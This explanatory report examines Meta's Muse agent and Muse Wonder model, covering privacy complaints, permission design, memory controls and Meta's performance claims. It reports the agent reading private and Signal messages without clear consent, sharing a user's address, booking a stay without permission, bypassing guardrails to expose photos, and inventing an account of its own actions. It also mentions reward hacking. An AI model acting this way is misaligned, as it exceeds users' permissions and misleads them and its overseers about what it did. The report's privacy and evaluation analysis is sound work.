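Developers had complained about the price from the start. 华尔街见闻 cites one who noted that the standard Muse Wonder costs the same per token as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 6 points higher at launch. Price per task is a fairer comparison, since models use different numbers of tokens. On the new index, Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per task and Muse Wonder about 30% less. Critics have a stronger case with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 55 and costs $1.27 per task.

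### Reviews that discuss the features by name

Few reviewers have discussed Active Memory or Active Focus by name, and no researcher or major outlet appears to have published a hands-on test of either. Keverenge wrote a paragraph about the features on launch day, based on Meta's descriptions, and called the result on unfamiliar tasks more interesting than the benchmark scores.

华尔街见闻 calls the two features Muse Wonder's real strength. It quotes a developer's prediction that Active Memory will set the model apart once it can work with people's emails, calendars and documents. The article concludes that it remains to be seen how well the model works in practice.

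The article also says that Meta trained Muse Wonder on a huge number of real-world failures so that it looks for alternatives when it gets stuck. That would be a sensible way to teach Active Focus, but Meta's launch post mentions only training on long and varied tasks. As an example of the features, the article describes a demonstration in which Muse Wonder keeps searching for rental homes, filters them by the user's requirements and contacts landlords. The demonstration shows that the model can do this, but not how often it succeeds.

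Reviews are scarce partly because Meta did not include Muse Wonder in the Muse app at launch, and the app is the obvious place to test personal memory. A serious test also takes time, because a reviewer has to tell an agent about their life for several weeks, let some of the facts change, and then see what it remembers.

Reviewers also had little everyday experience to draw on, because most people had not yet given such jobs to agents. Dellinger reports that AI agents ordered only 500 of the 320 million trips that Uber and Uber Eats drivers made in the week of Halloween.

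## Access to private messages and control over what Muse remembers

A personal agent gets much of its information about someone from messages, email and calendars, so its memory depends on access to private data. Within three weeks of the Muse agent's launch in September 2026, people complained that it had read messages they never meant it to see. Meta had not yet put Muse Wonder into the agent, so the complaints are not evidence about how well Active Memory or Active Focus works. But they raise the question, important for both, of how long a permission should last once an agent can remember it.

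### The complaints in September

Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had read private messages in Apple's Messages app on a Mac without being asked. On 30 September, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* cited the case as a warning about agents with broad permissions. Two days earlier, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) had gone much further, alleging that Muse uploaded messages to Meta's cloud even when people explicitly told it not to.

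Meta denied reading Aten's messages without consent. Alexandr Wang said of the complaints that some people had authorized the access earlier in a conversation and "then may have forgotten about that".

In *Muse privacy and trust*, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) tested whether secret access was technically possible. Reece added test code to a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox, which confines an app to its own files. The code tried to open the database where Messages stores conversations, but macOS blocked it because Reece had not given the app Full Disk Access, a setting that lets an app open most files on the computer. Reece then tried to reach the database through Terminal, a program that may already have this access, and macOS displayed a new request for approval. Reece thinks Aten would have noticed such a request.

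The test is good evidence that Muse can't read the Messages database unless the user has changed a setting. It doesn't show which settings Aten had changed, and it doesn't cover messages visible on the screen, which an app can read in other ways.

Muse's own account did not help establish what happened. Its first explanation was that it had read Aten's notifications, which Reece calls a clear hallucination. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an action even without a record of what happened. A log kept by the surrounding software would be better evidence, and Reece notes that the events are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

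Wang's explanation could be correct for some users, but those who had forgotten giving permission could still reasonably complain that Muse was acting on it.

The Foundation also describes a user who asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer the user's home address. The buyer drove half an hour to collect the keyboard and left without it, because Muse had not told the user that anyone was coming. An agent may need an address to arrange a sale, but that doesn't give it permission to share the address with a stranger.

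### How Muse could read encrypted messages

In November, Reuters published an investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app (Constantin, 2026, *'An extreme privacy violation'*). She did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. Reuters worked with Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to reproduce the access.

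Signal's encryption protects a message as it travels between devices. The receiving device has to decrypt the message to display it, so an app that can read notifications or the screen can read the text without breaking the encryption.

| Route to the messages | Permission it needs | What happened in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications on an Android phone | Notification access | Muse read Signal messages |
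| The screen of a Mac | Accessibility and screen recording | Muse read Signal messages |
| The Messages database on a Mac | Full Disk Access | macOS blocked Reece's test app, which lacked the permission |
| An iPhone | | The requests that worked on the other devices failed |

On a Mac, people have to allow accessibility access and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen, according to Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*. A Meta spokesperson said Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications, but one employee found that Muse could read them by default. Both accounts may be true, because Meta says its employees use different versions of Muse from the public.

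Even two confirmations may not make clear to people what they are agreeing to. The term "screen recording" describes a technical ability and doesn't mention Signal. Someone who clicks "allow" so that Muse can fill in a form may also be letting it read a chat open in the next window, without knowingly agreeing to have their messages read.

Other posts described messages that seemed to belong to someone else. During a chat about weather for fishing, Muse gave an employee two exact bank balances. It offered to help another employee buy a coffee table, which the employee said was "not my conversation". A member of Meta's Superintelligence team said that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it appeared to make up things to say, which tended to concern money, security or safety.

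Ma writes that the stray messages were confirmed hallucinations, but Constantin writes that Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the data or shown users someone else's. Meta called the incidents isolated and said it had fixed many of the hallucinations. Hallucination is a plausible explanation for the bank balances, although an employee could check them only against their own accounts. It is a poor explanation for the Signal reminder, because Reuters showed that Muse could read Signal messages.

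Neither report names the model involved in these incidents. They could involve Muse Spark, a later model or a version available only to employees, so they shouldn't be used to judge Muse Wonder.

### How Muse asks for permission

Muse asks for permission when people connect a service, and they choose how much access Muse gets. They can let it read their email, for example, without letting it send any. Axios reports that people can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

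The second point comes when Muse is about to act. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) says that a separate program called Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or asks the user, and that Muse can't override the decision. Muse should ask before it sends an email or makes a purchase, but it can carry out less risky tasks that the user has already authorized. Meta also promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. In a case like Aten's, the trail should show whether Muse opened the messages, but it would be more useful if it also recorded which permission Muse relied on.

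Permissions are safer in a separate record than in the agent's ordinary memory. If a permission is only one note among thousands, the model may retrieve the wrong note or apply the permission too broadly, and an outsider may be able to plant a false one. Software can enforce the permissions in a separate record whatever the model remembers. Wang's remark suggests that people gave some permissions in conversation, but it doesn't explain how Muse decided what they covered.

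The checks have not always worked. One employee said that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. On launch day, Katie Paul of Reuters reported that another employee had asked Muse to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and that Muse bypassed its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos. Meta did not comment on the photo incident, which resembles Active Focus gone wrong because the agent bypassed a protection to finish its task.

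### How long a permission should last

Ines, the invented user from earlier, could let her agent read her messages once, for the length of a task, or until she withdraws permission. Suppose she gives it 24 tasks a year that involve her messages. Each task lasts five days, no two overlap, and the agent needs to read her messages 15 times per task. She takes ten seconds to answer each permission request.

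| Permission lasts for | Requests a year | Time spent answering | When the agent can read her messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 360 | 1 hour | Only for each approved look |
| One task | 24 | 4 minutes | 120 days a year |
| Until withdrawn | 1 | 10 seconds | 365 days a year |

Giving permission until she withdraws it saves Ines less than four minutes a year compared with giving it for each task, but the agent then has access to her messages for another 245 days when no task requires it. Because messages are so private, permission for each task seems better.

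Asking before every action takes longer than the hour in the table, because the agent has to wait for Ines to reply. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, points out that an agent that needs approvals can work only as fast as its user answers notifications. If Ines takes 20 minutes to reply on average, 15 requests in a row add five hours to a job.

Frequent requests also encourage people to approve without reading, a risk Meta executives acknowledged to Axios. Suppose an agent would take ten harmful actions in a year if nobody stopped it. If it asks about everything, Ines might read only 30% of the requests properly and stop three of the ten. If it asks only about sensitive actions, the requests might cover eight of the ten, but she might read 90% of them properly and stop about seven.

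How long a permission should last therefore depends on what the agent wants to do. Each payment needs its own approval, but Ines could reasonably give the agent standing permission to see when she is free, because it needs to check often and doing so reveals little.

An agent's permission to read messages may end after five days, but a note it saved from them can remain for years. Ines might think her agent no longer has access to a conversation about her health when it still has a summary. A time limit should therefore cover the notes as well. The agent could delete them at the end of the task unless she chooses to keep them.

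An agent with a good memory can also reuse old permissions more easily, and a persistent agent has more reason to do so. In March, Ines lets the agent read her bank statements to work out a budget. In October, a rental agency asks for proof of income. The agent remembers the statements and the permission, and sending a statement would meet the request. But Ines allowed the agent only to read the statements, and only for the budget. A useful record of her permission would specify which data it covers, for what purpose, who may receive the data and when the permission ends. The agent would have to ask again if any of these changed.

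Meta says it trained the Muse Wonder models to avoid sharing private information without permission (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). That training should help with the bank statement and cases like the home address, but it is less relevant to what an agent reads or keeps. Besides this training, Meta recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action.

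The agent should let most permissions expire but keep each refusal until Ines changes her mind. If it forgets that she said yes, it asks her one unnecessary question. But if it forgets that she refused to share her passport, it may send a copy to the next agency that wants one, and she can't get that copy back.

Some permissions will still last for months because asking again would be a nuisance. An agent could show Ines a list of these every three months, including when she gave each one and when the agent last used it. She would have only four lists a year to read, and they would address the forgetting that Wang described.

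### Seeing, correcting and deleting memories

Meta says people can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. They can also change Muse's access to a service, or disconnect the service, at any time.

The audit trail shows what Muse has done, but Meta's launch announcement doesn't mention a list of what it remembers or a separate way to correct a memory. People can presumably correct Muse in conversation, but this works only for mistakes they notice. Ines would have no reason to ask her agent to forget a wrong guess about her health if she didn't know it had made one. She could ask the agent what it remembers, but its answer may leave things out. A page that displayed the stored notes directly would be more reliable.

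Forgetting one fact may also require several deletions. If Ines asks the agent to forget her dog, it has to remove the note from April and any summary that mentions the dog. The vet's emails would still be in her inbox, and the agent could learn about the dog from them again. To prevent this, a good system would keep a small record that she doesn't want this fact saved.

Disconnecting her email would prevent that, but it might not delete notes the agent had already made. The safest course is to disconnect the service and also ask Muse to forget what it learned there.

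Meta says it keeps passwords in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. If this works as described, passwords shouldn't end up among Muse's memories.

### Friends and relatives who do not use Muse

The user has these controls, but an agent's memory also contains information about other people. In the example, the agent has stored the rent limit of Ines's sister and the fact that her brother has the dog. Neither agreed to this or can ask the agent to forget it. Krištopaitytė (2026) makes this criticism of Muse in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* and says there is no way to opt out.

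Walsh (2026) goes much further in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*. Citing a TIME report on Muse's internal instructions, Walsh says the agent builds profiles of people's relationships, including with people who have never installed it, and updates them hourly. The article is a polemic, and its title conflicts with Meta's promise to keep Muse data away from its advertising systems. But the basic concern doesn't depend on Walsh's account, because Meta itself advertises that Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions, which can reveal an illness or a religion.

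An agent has to save some information about other people to plan a dinner party, but it could save only what the task needs, such as "no nuts" rather than a friend's medical history. It could also delete the note after the dinner unless the user expects to invite the same people again.

### Training, advertising and retention

By default, Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its models, but people can opt out. Opting out doesn't delete memories, so the agent can still remember Ines's rent limit after she opts out. Deleting the limit from the agent's memory doesn't undo any training that has already used the conversation.

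Meta says it does not share Muse conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its advertising systems. Muse had no advertising at launch. Meta's promise may not cover actions Muse takes on other services. For example, if Muse lists a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, the listing becomes activity on Facebook, and Facebook's terms presumably apply.

The virtual machine holds the main copy of a user's data. Sheasha writes that limited data leaves it for inference (running the model) and telemetry (technical reports on how the system is working). Any memory the agent retrieves for a task would probably have to leave the machine for inference, since the model needs the text to use it. Meta didn't say in its launch announcement how long it keeps conversations or memories.

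Meta planned to offer a more private version, Muse Confidential VM, before the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. Zuckerberg told Sources that "Even Meta cannot see the content that is in there", and that he had helped recruit Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, to work on it. This would be an improvement for people who don't trust Meta with their data, but it would do little to stop an agent from reading more than its user intended, because the agent would still need to read the data to do its work.

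Developers have different terms, which depend on how they pay:

| Product | Does Meta train on the data? | Can the user change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse agent | Yes, by default | Yes, by opting out |
| Muse Code subscription | Yes, by default, on code and conversations | Yes, by switching off Contributor mode |
| Muse Wonder through the API, pay as you go | No, according to PyTorchKR | No need |

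A developer can easily have both a Muse Code subscription and a separate API key. The Rundown University, citing Meta's documentation, says that a subscription covers only its own Muse Code credential and that any additional API keys are pay-as-you-go. The same private code could therefore fall under different training terms depending on which credential a program uses, so developers should check which one is in use before they submit a client's work.

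Meta's promises about the Muse agent don't automatically extend to agents that other companies build on the Muse Wonder API. People who use one of those agents need to check that company's terms to find out who can read their memories and how to delete them.

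## The November 2026 models for Muse and Meta AI

On 6 November 2026 Meta put specialized models, trained using Muse Wonder, into the Muse agent and the Meta AI assistant. Meta said the models brought Active Memory and Active Focus to everyone who used either product. The date comes from a short item on the Chinese technology news site DoNews, *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本* (2026), which describes the models as specialized versions of existing Meta models. So most people who talk to Muse are probably still not talking to Muse Wonder itself.

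The release to "everyone" excluded the European Union, where Muse arrived a month later. Meta suggests people there could use Muse to book a ski weekend in the French Alps, or to find fashion in Milan based on their saved Reels (Meta's short videos). The Milan example draws on personal information, but Muse can look up a list of saved videos without remembering any earlier conversation.

### How Meta made the models

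Meta had announced in October that it would use Muse Wonder to develop specialized models, and it released them 25 days later. That is little time to build models from scratch, so Meta more likely trained existing ones further, though it may have started before October. Meta also planned to use Muse Wonder itself for "artifact generation" (making things such as documents or small apps) and other work that needs more intelligence.

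In its November posts, Meta says only that it trained the models using Muse Wonder, which could mean several things. When Meta released the smaller Muse Glimmer in August, Hugging Face (2026), which hosts AI models, called it "distilled from Muse". Distillation would be a natural choice for the November models too, but Meta has not confirmed it.

In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a stronger "teacher". At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. A common measure of the gap between them is

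*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for option *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's. Suppose Ines, the invented user from earlier, asks for a flat without mentioning her budget. To keep the example simple, the model chooses between three actions instead of thousands of tokens.

| Next action | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
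| Search the memory store | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Ask Ines a question | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Answer at once | 10% | 70% | 20% |

Training reduces the gap from 0.82 to 0.04. The student now usually looks for the budget first and may cost much less to run than the teacher. It also copies the teacher's faults, so if the teacher relies too much on old notes, the student probably will too.

Muse Wonder could also have helped train a student model without being imitated, by writing practice conversations, playing the user in simulated tasks, or scoring the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A student trained on scores can sometimes outperform its grader, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. But a grader that is easily fooled would encourage reward hacking.

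### The 2.4-fold reduction in forgetting

Meta says the upgraded models in Muse forget information critical to a user's goals 2.4 times less often, which is a reduction of about 58%. The announcement does not give the starting rate, the tasks or the sample size, but it refers to a longer post on Meta's research blog.

The starting rate makes a large difference to users. Suppose Ines gives Muse 200 tasks a year that depend on something she told it earlier. If the rate fell from 24% to 10%, Muse would forget something important in 20 tasks instead of 48. That is over two fewer mistakes a month, and she would very likely notice. If the rate fell from 2.4% to 1%, the number would drop from about five a year to two, and she could easily miss the change.

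A low starting rate also makes the improvement harder to establish. The table assumes that Meta tested the old and new models on 500 tasks each and that the two sets of results are independent. The last column shows the range of true reductions consistent with the result at the 95% level.

| Old rate | New rate | Tasks with forgetting, old and new | Plausible range for the true reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
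| 24% | 10% | 120 and 50 | 1.8-fold to 3.3-fold |
| 12% | 5% | 60 and 25 | 1.5-fold to 3.8-fold |
| 2.4% | 1% | 12 and 5 | 0.9-fold to 6.8-fold |

All three rows show a 2.4-fold reduction, but in the last one chance could explain the whole difference.

The size of the improvement also depends on whether Meta counted forgotten facts or spoiled tasks. Ines's flat search required Muse to remember her rent limit, her office address and who lived with her. If Muse forgets each fact 24% of the time, independently of the others, it forgets at least one in 56% of such searches (1 − 0.76³). At 10%, it forgets at least one in 27% (1 − 0.9³). A 2.4-fold reduction in forgotten facts therefore reduces spoiled searches 2.1-fold.

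A model can also forget less by retrieving more of everything, including outdated notes. For example, the old model might forget a needed fact in 24 of 100 tasks and act on stale information in 4 others, for 28 failures. The new one might forget in 10 and act on stale information in 12 others, for 22 failures. Forgetting would fall 2.4-fold, but total failures would fall by only about a fifth. Meta would need to publish both rates to rule this out.

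### The 67% improvement in getting unstuck

Sources describe the second figure differently. Meta announced a 67% improvement in getting unstuck, while Zuckerberg described it as an improvement in self-correcting and completing everyday tasks. DoNews, paraphrasing Meta, wrote that the completion rate rose by 67% when something unexpected happened during an everyday task.

These versions would count different things. Suppose Muse attempts 100 everyday tasks and completes all 60 that go smoothly. Of the 40 that hit an obstacle, it completes 12 with the old model and 20 with the new one. Its success rate after an obstacle rises from 30% to 50%, an improvement of 67%, but the total number of tasks it completes rises from 72 to 80, an improvement of 11%.

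If the 67% applied to all everyday tasks, the old model must have completed fewer than 60% of them, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. That would be surprisingly low for an agent that Meta had spent seven months making reliable. DoNews's wording avoids this problem and is fairly consistent with the other two, so it is probably the closest to what Meta measured.

Even if the set of tasks is right, "67%" could refer to more than one calculation. The table shows what each would mean for an agent that used to succeed 30% of the time.

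| Meaning of "67%" | New success rate | Highest possible starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate is 67% higher than before | 50% | Just under 60% |
| The success rate rose by 67 percentage points | 97% | 33% |
| There are 67% fewer failures | 77% | Any rate below 100% |

Companies usually intend the first meaning when they report that a rate has improved by 67%, but the same figure could describe very different products. An agent that went from 6% to 10% would still rarely recover from a setback, while one that went from 45% to 75% would recover most of the time.

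The figure also depends on the length of the tasks. In the earlier example, an agent makes a mistake at 2% of steps. If the share of mistakes it repairs rises from 30% to 50%, its chance of finishing improves by a little over a fifth on a 50-step task but more than doubles on a 200-step task. Meta could therefore get a larger percentage from the same improvement in skill by choosing longer tasks.

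With 50 tasks for each model, a rise from 30% to 50% would have a standard error of nearly 10 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 39 points.

As with FocusBench, the figure also doesn't show whether any of the extra successes came from ignoring a user's refusal.

### Which models Meta compared

Meta most likely compared the new models with the version of Muse Spark 1.3 that ran Muse at its launch. When Meta released Spark 1.3 on 2 September, Alexandr Wang said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) that the model's usability improvements would be really helpful for personal agents.

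Peter James, a Muse user, found more direct evidence about the older system in the logs that Muse kept on the virtual machine. In September, James (2026) reported in *Is Meta’s Muse secretly running an OpenAI model?* that all but one session had run on a Meta model labelled Avocado. The exception was run by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job. Its label, "azure/muse-special", led James to a software component for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

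The logs come from one person's account and don't show what Meta used as its baseline, but they suggest that Muse could send parts of a job to different models. If Meta also changed how it divided the work in November, some of the improvement could come from that change rather than the new training.

Meta admitted to raising Llama 4's benchmark scores with specialized versions it had not released, while the public version performed worse (Fortune, 2026). That gives people a reason to ask exactly which versions Meta tested this time. In November Meta gave users the specialized models, so that problem would not arise if it tested the versions it released. Meta could settle the question by naming the versions on both sides of the comparison.

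A comparison with Muse Wonder would be just as informative. Suppose the old models forgot something critical in 24% of tasks, the new models in 10% and Muse Wonder in 6%. The new models would then have closed 78% of the gap between the old models and Muse Wonder (14 of 18 points). If Muse Wonder's rate were 1%, the 2.4-fold figure would be the same, but the new models would have closed only 61% of the gap, and a subscriber might have good reason to pay for the larger model.

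### What changed in Meta AI

Meta described the change to Meta AI but gave no figures. According to DoNews, Active Memory lets the assistant remember key information and retrieve it when an earlier conversation is relevant, so people can more easily build on past conversations. For example, someone who discussed a knee injury in October could ask for an exercise plan in November and get one that avoids running.

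DoNews reports that Muse and Meta AI both received the two features, but it describes the persistence only in Muse. Active Focus is probably needed less often in Meta AI, since a general assistant often answers in a single step. It could still help when a web search returns nothing useful and the assistant has to try other search terms, or when the assistant finds a mistake in its own calculation.

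The figures for Muse shouldn't be applied to Meta AI, because people use the two products differently. For example, if only 5% of questions to Meta AI depended on something from an earlier conversation, cutting the forgetting rate on those questions from 24% to 10% would reduce the share of all answers spoiled by forgetting from 1.2% to 0.5%.

The new memory could also make answers to the other 95% of questions worse. If it added an irrelevant fact to 1% of those answers, it would affect 0.95% of all answers, more than the 0.7 points gained from better recall. Mentioning the knee injury in an answer about train times would be a small annoyance, but an embarrassing one if a colleague were looking at the screen. For an assistant that mostly answers short questions, leaving out irrelevant memories may matter more than improving recall.

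It is also unclear whether the two products share memories. Meta AI may not have access to the rent limit Ines gave Muse, and asking one product to forget something may not remove it from the other.

### Reactions and later changes

Nobody outside Meta appears to have published a test of the November models by early December. DoNews repeated Meta's figures without testing the models.

Meta's other releases that week make it harder to judge the upgrade from ratings or usage. Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) announced spoken conversation and animated avatars for the Muse app on 5 November, one day before the upgrade. If people used Muse more or gave it better reviews in the following weeks, the reason may have been that they liked talking to it, not that the upgrade had improved it.

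Muse Ember followed on 9 November. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists jobs for it such as calling tools, extracting information and reading long documents. A personal agent also does these jobs, but that is not evidence that Ember is one of the specialized models.

Ordinary users can't easily run the old and new models side by side. Someone who kept records from September or October could give Muse the same tasks again, and might be able to confirm from the session logs that the model had changed. Repeating only the tasks on which Muse got stuck would exaggerate the improvement. If the old model would have completed 30% of them on a second try, 6 successes out of 20 would show no improvement. A fairer test would repeat every recorded task, including those that Muse completed the first time.
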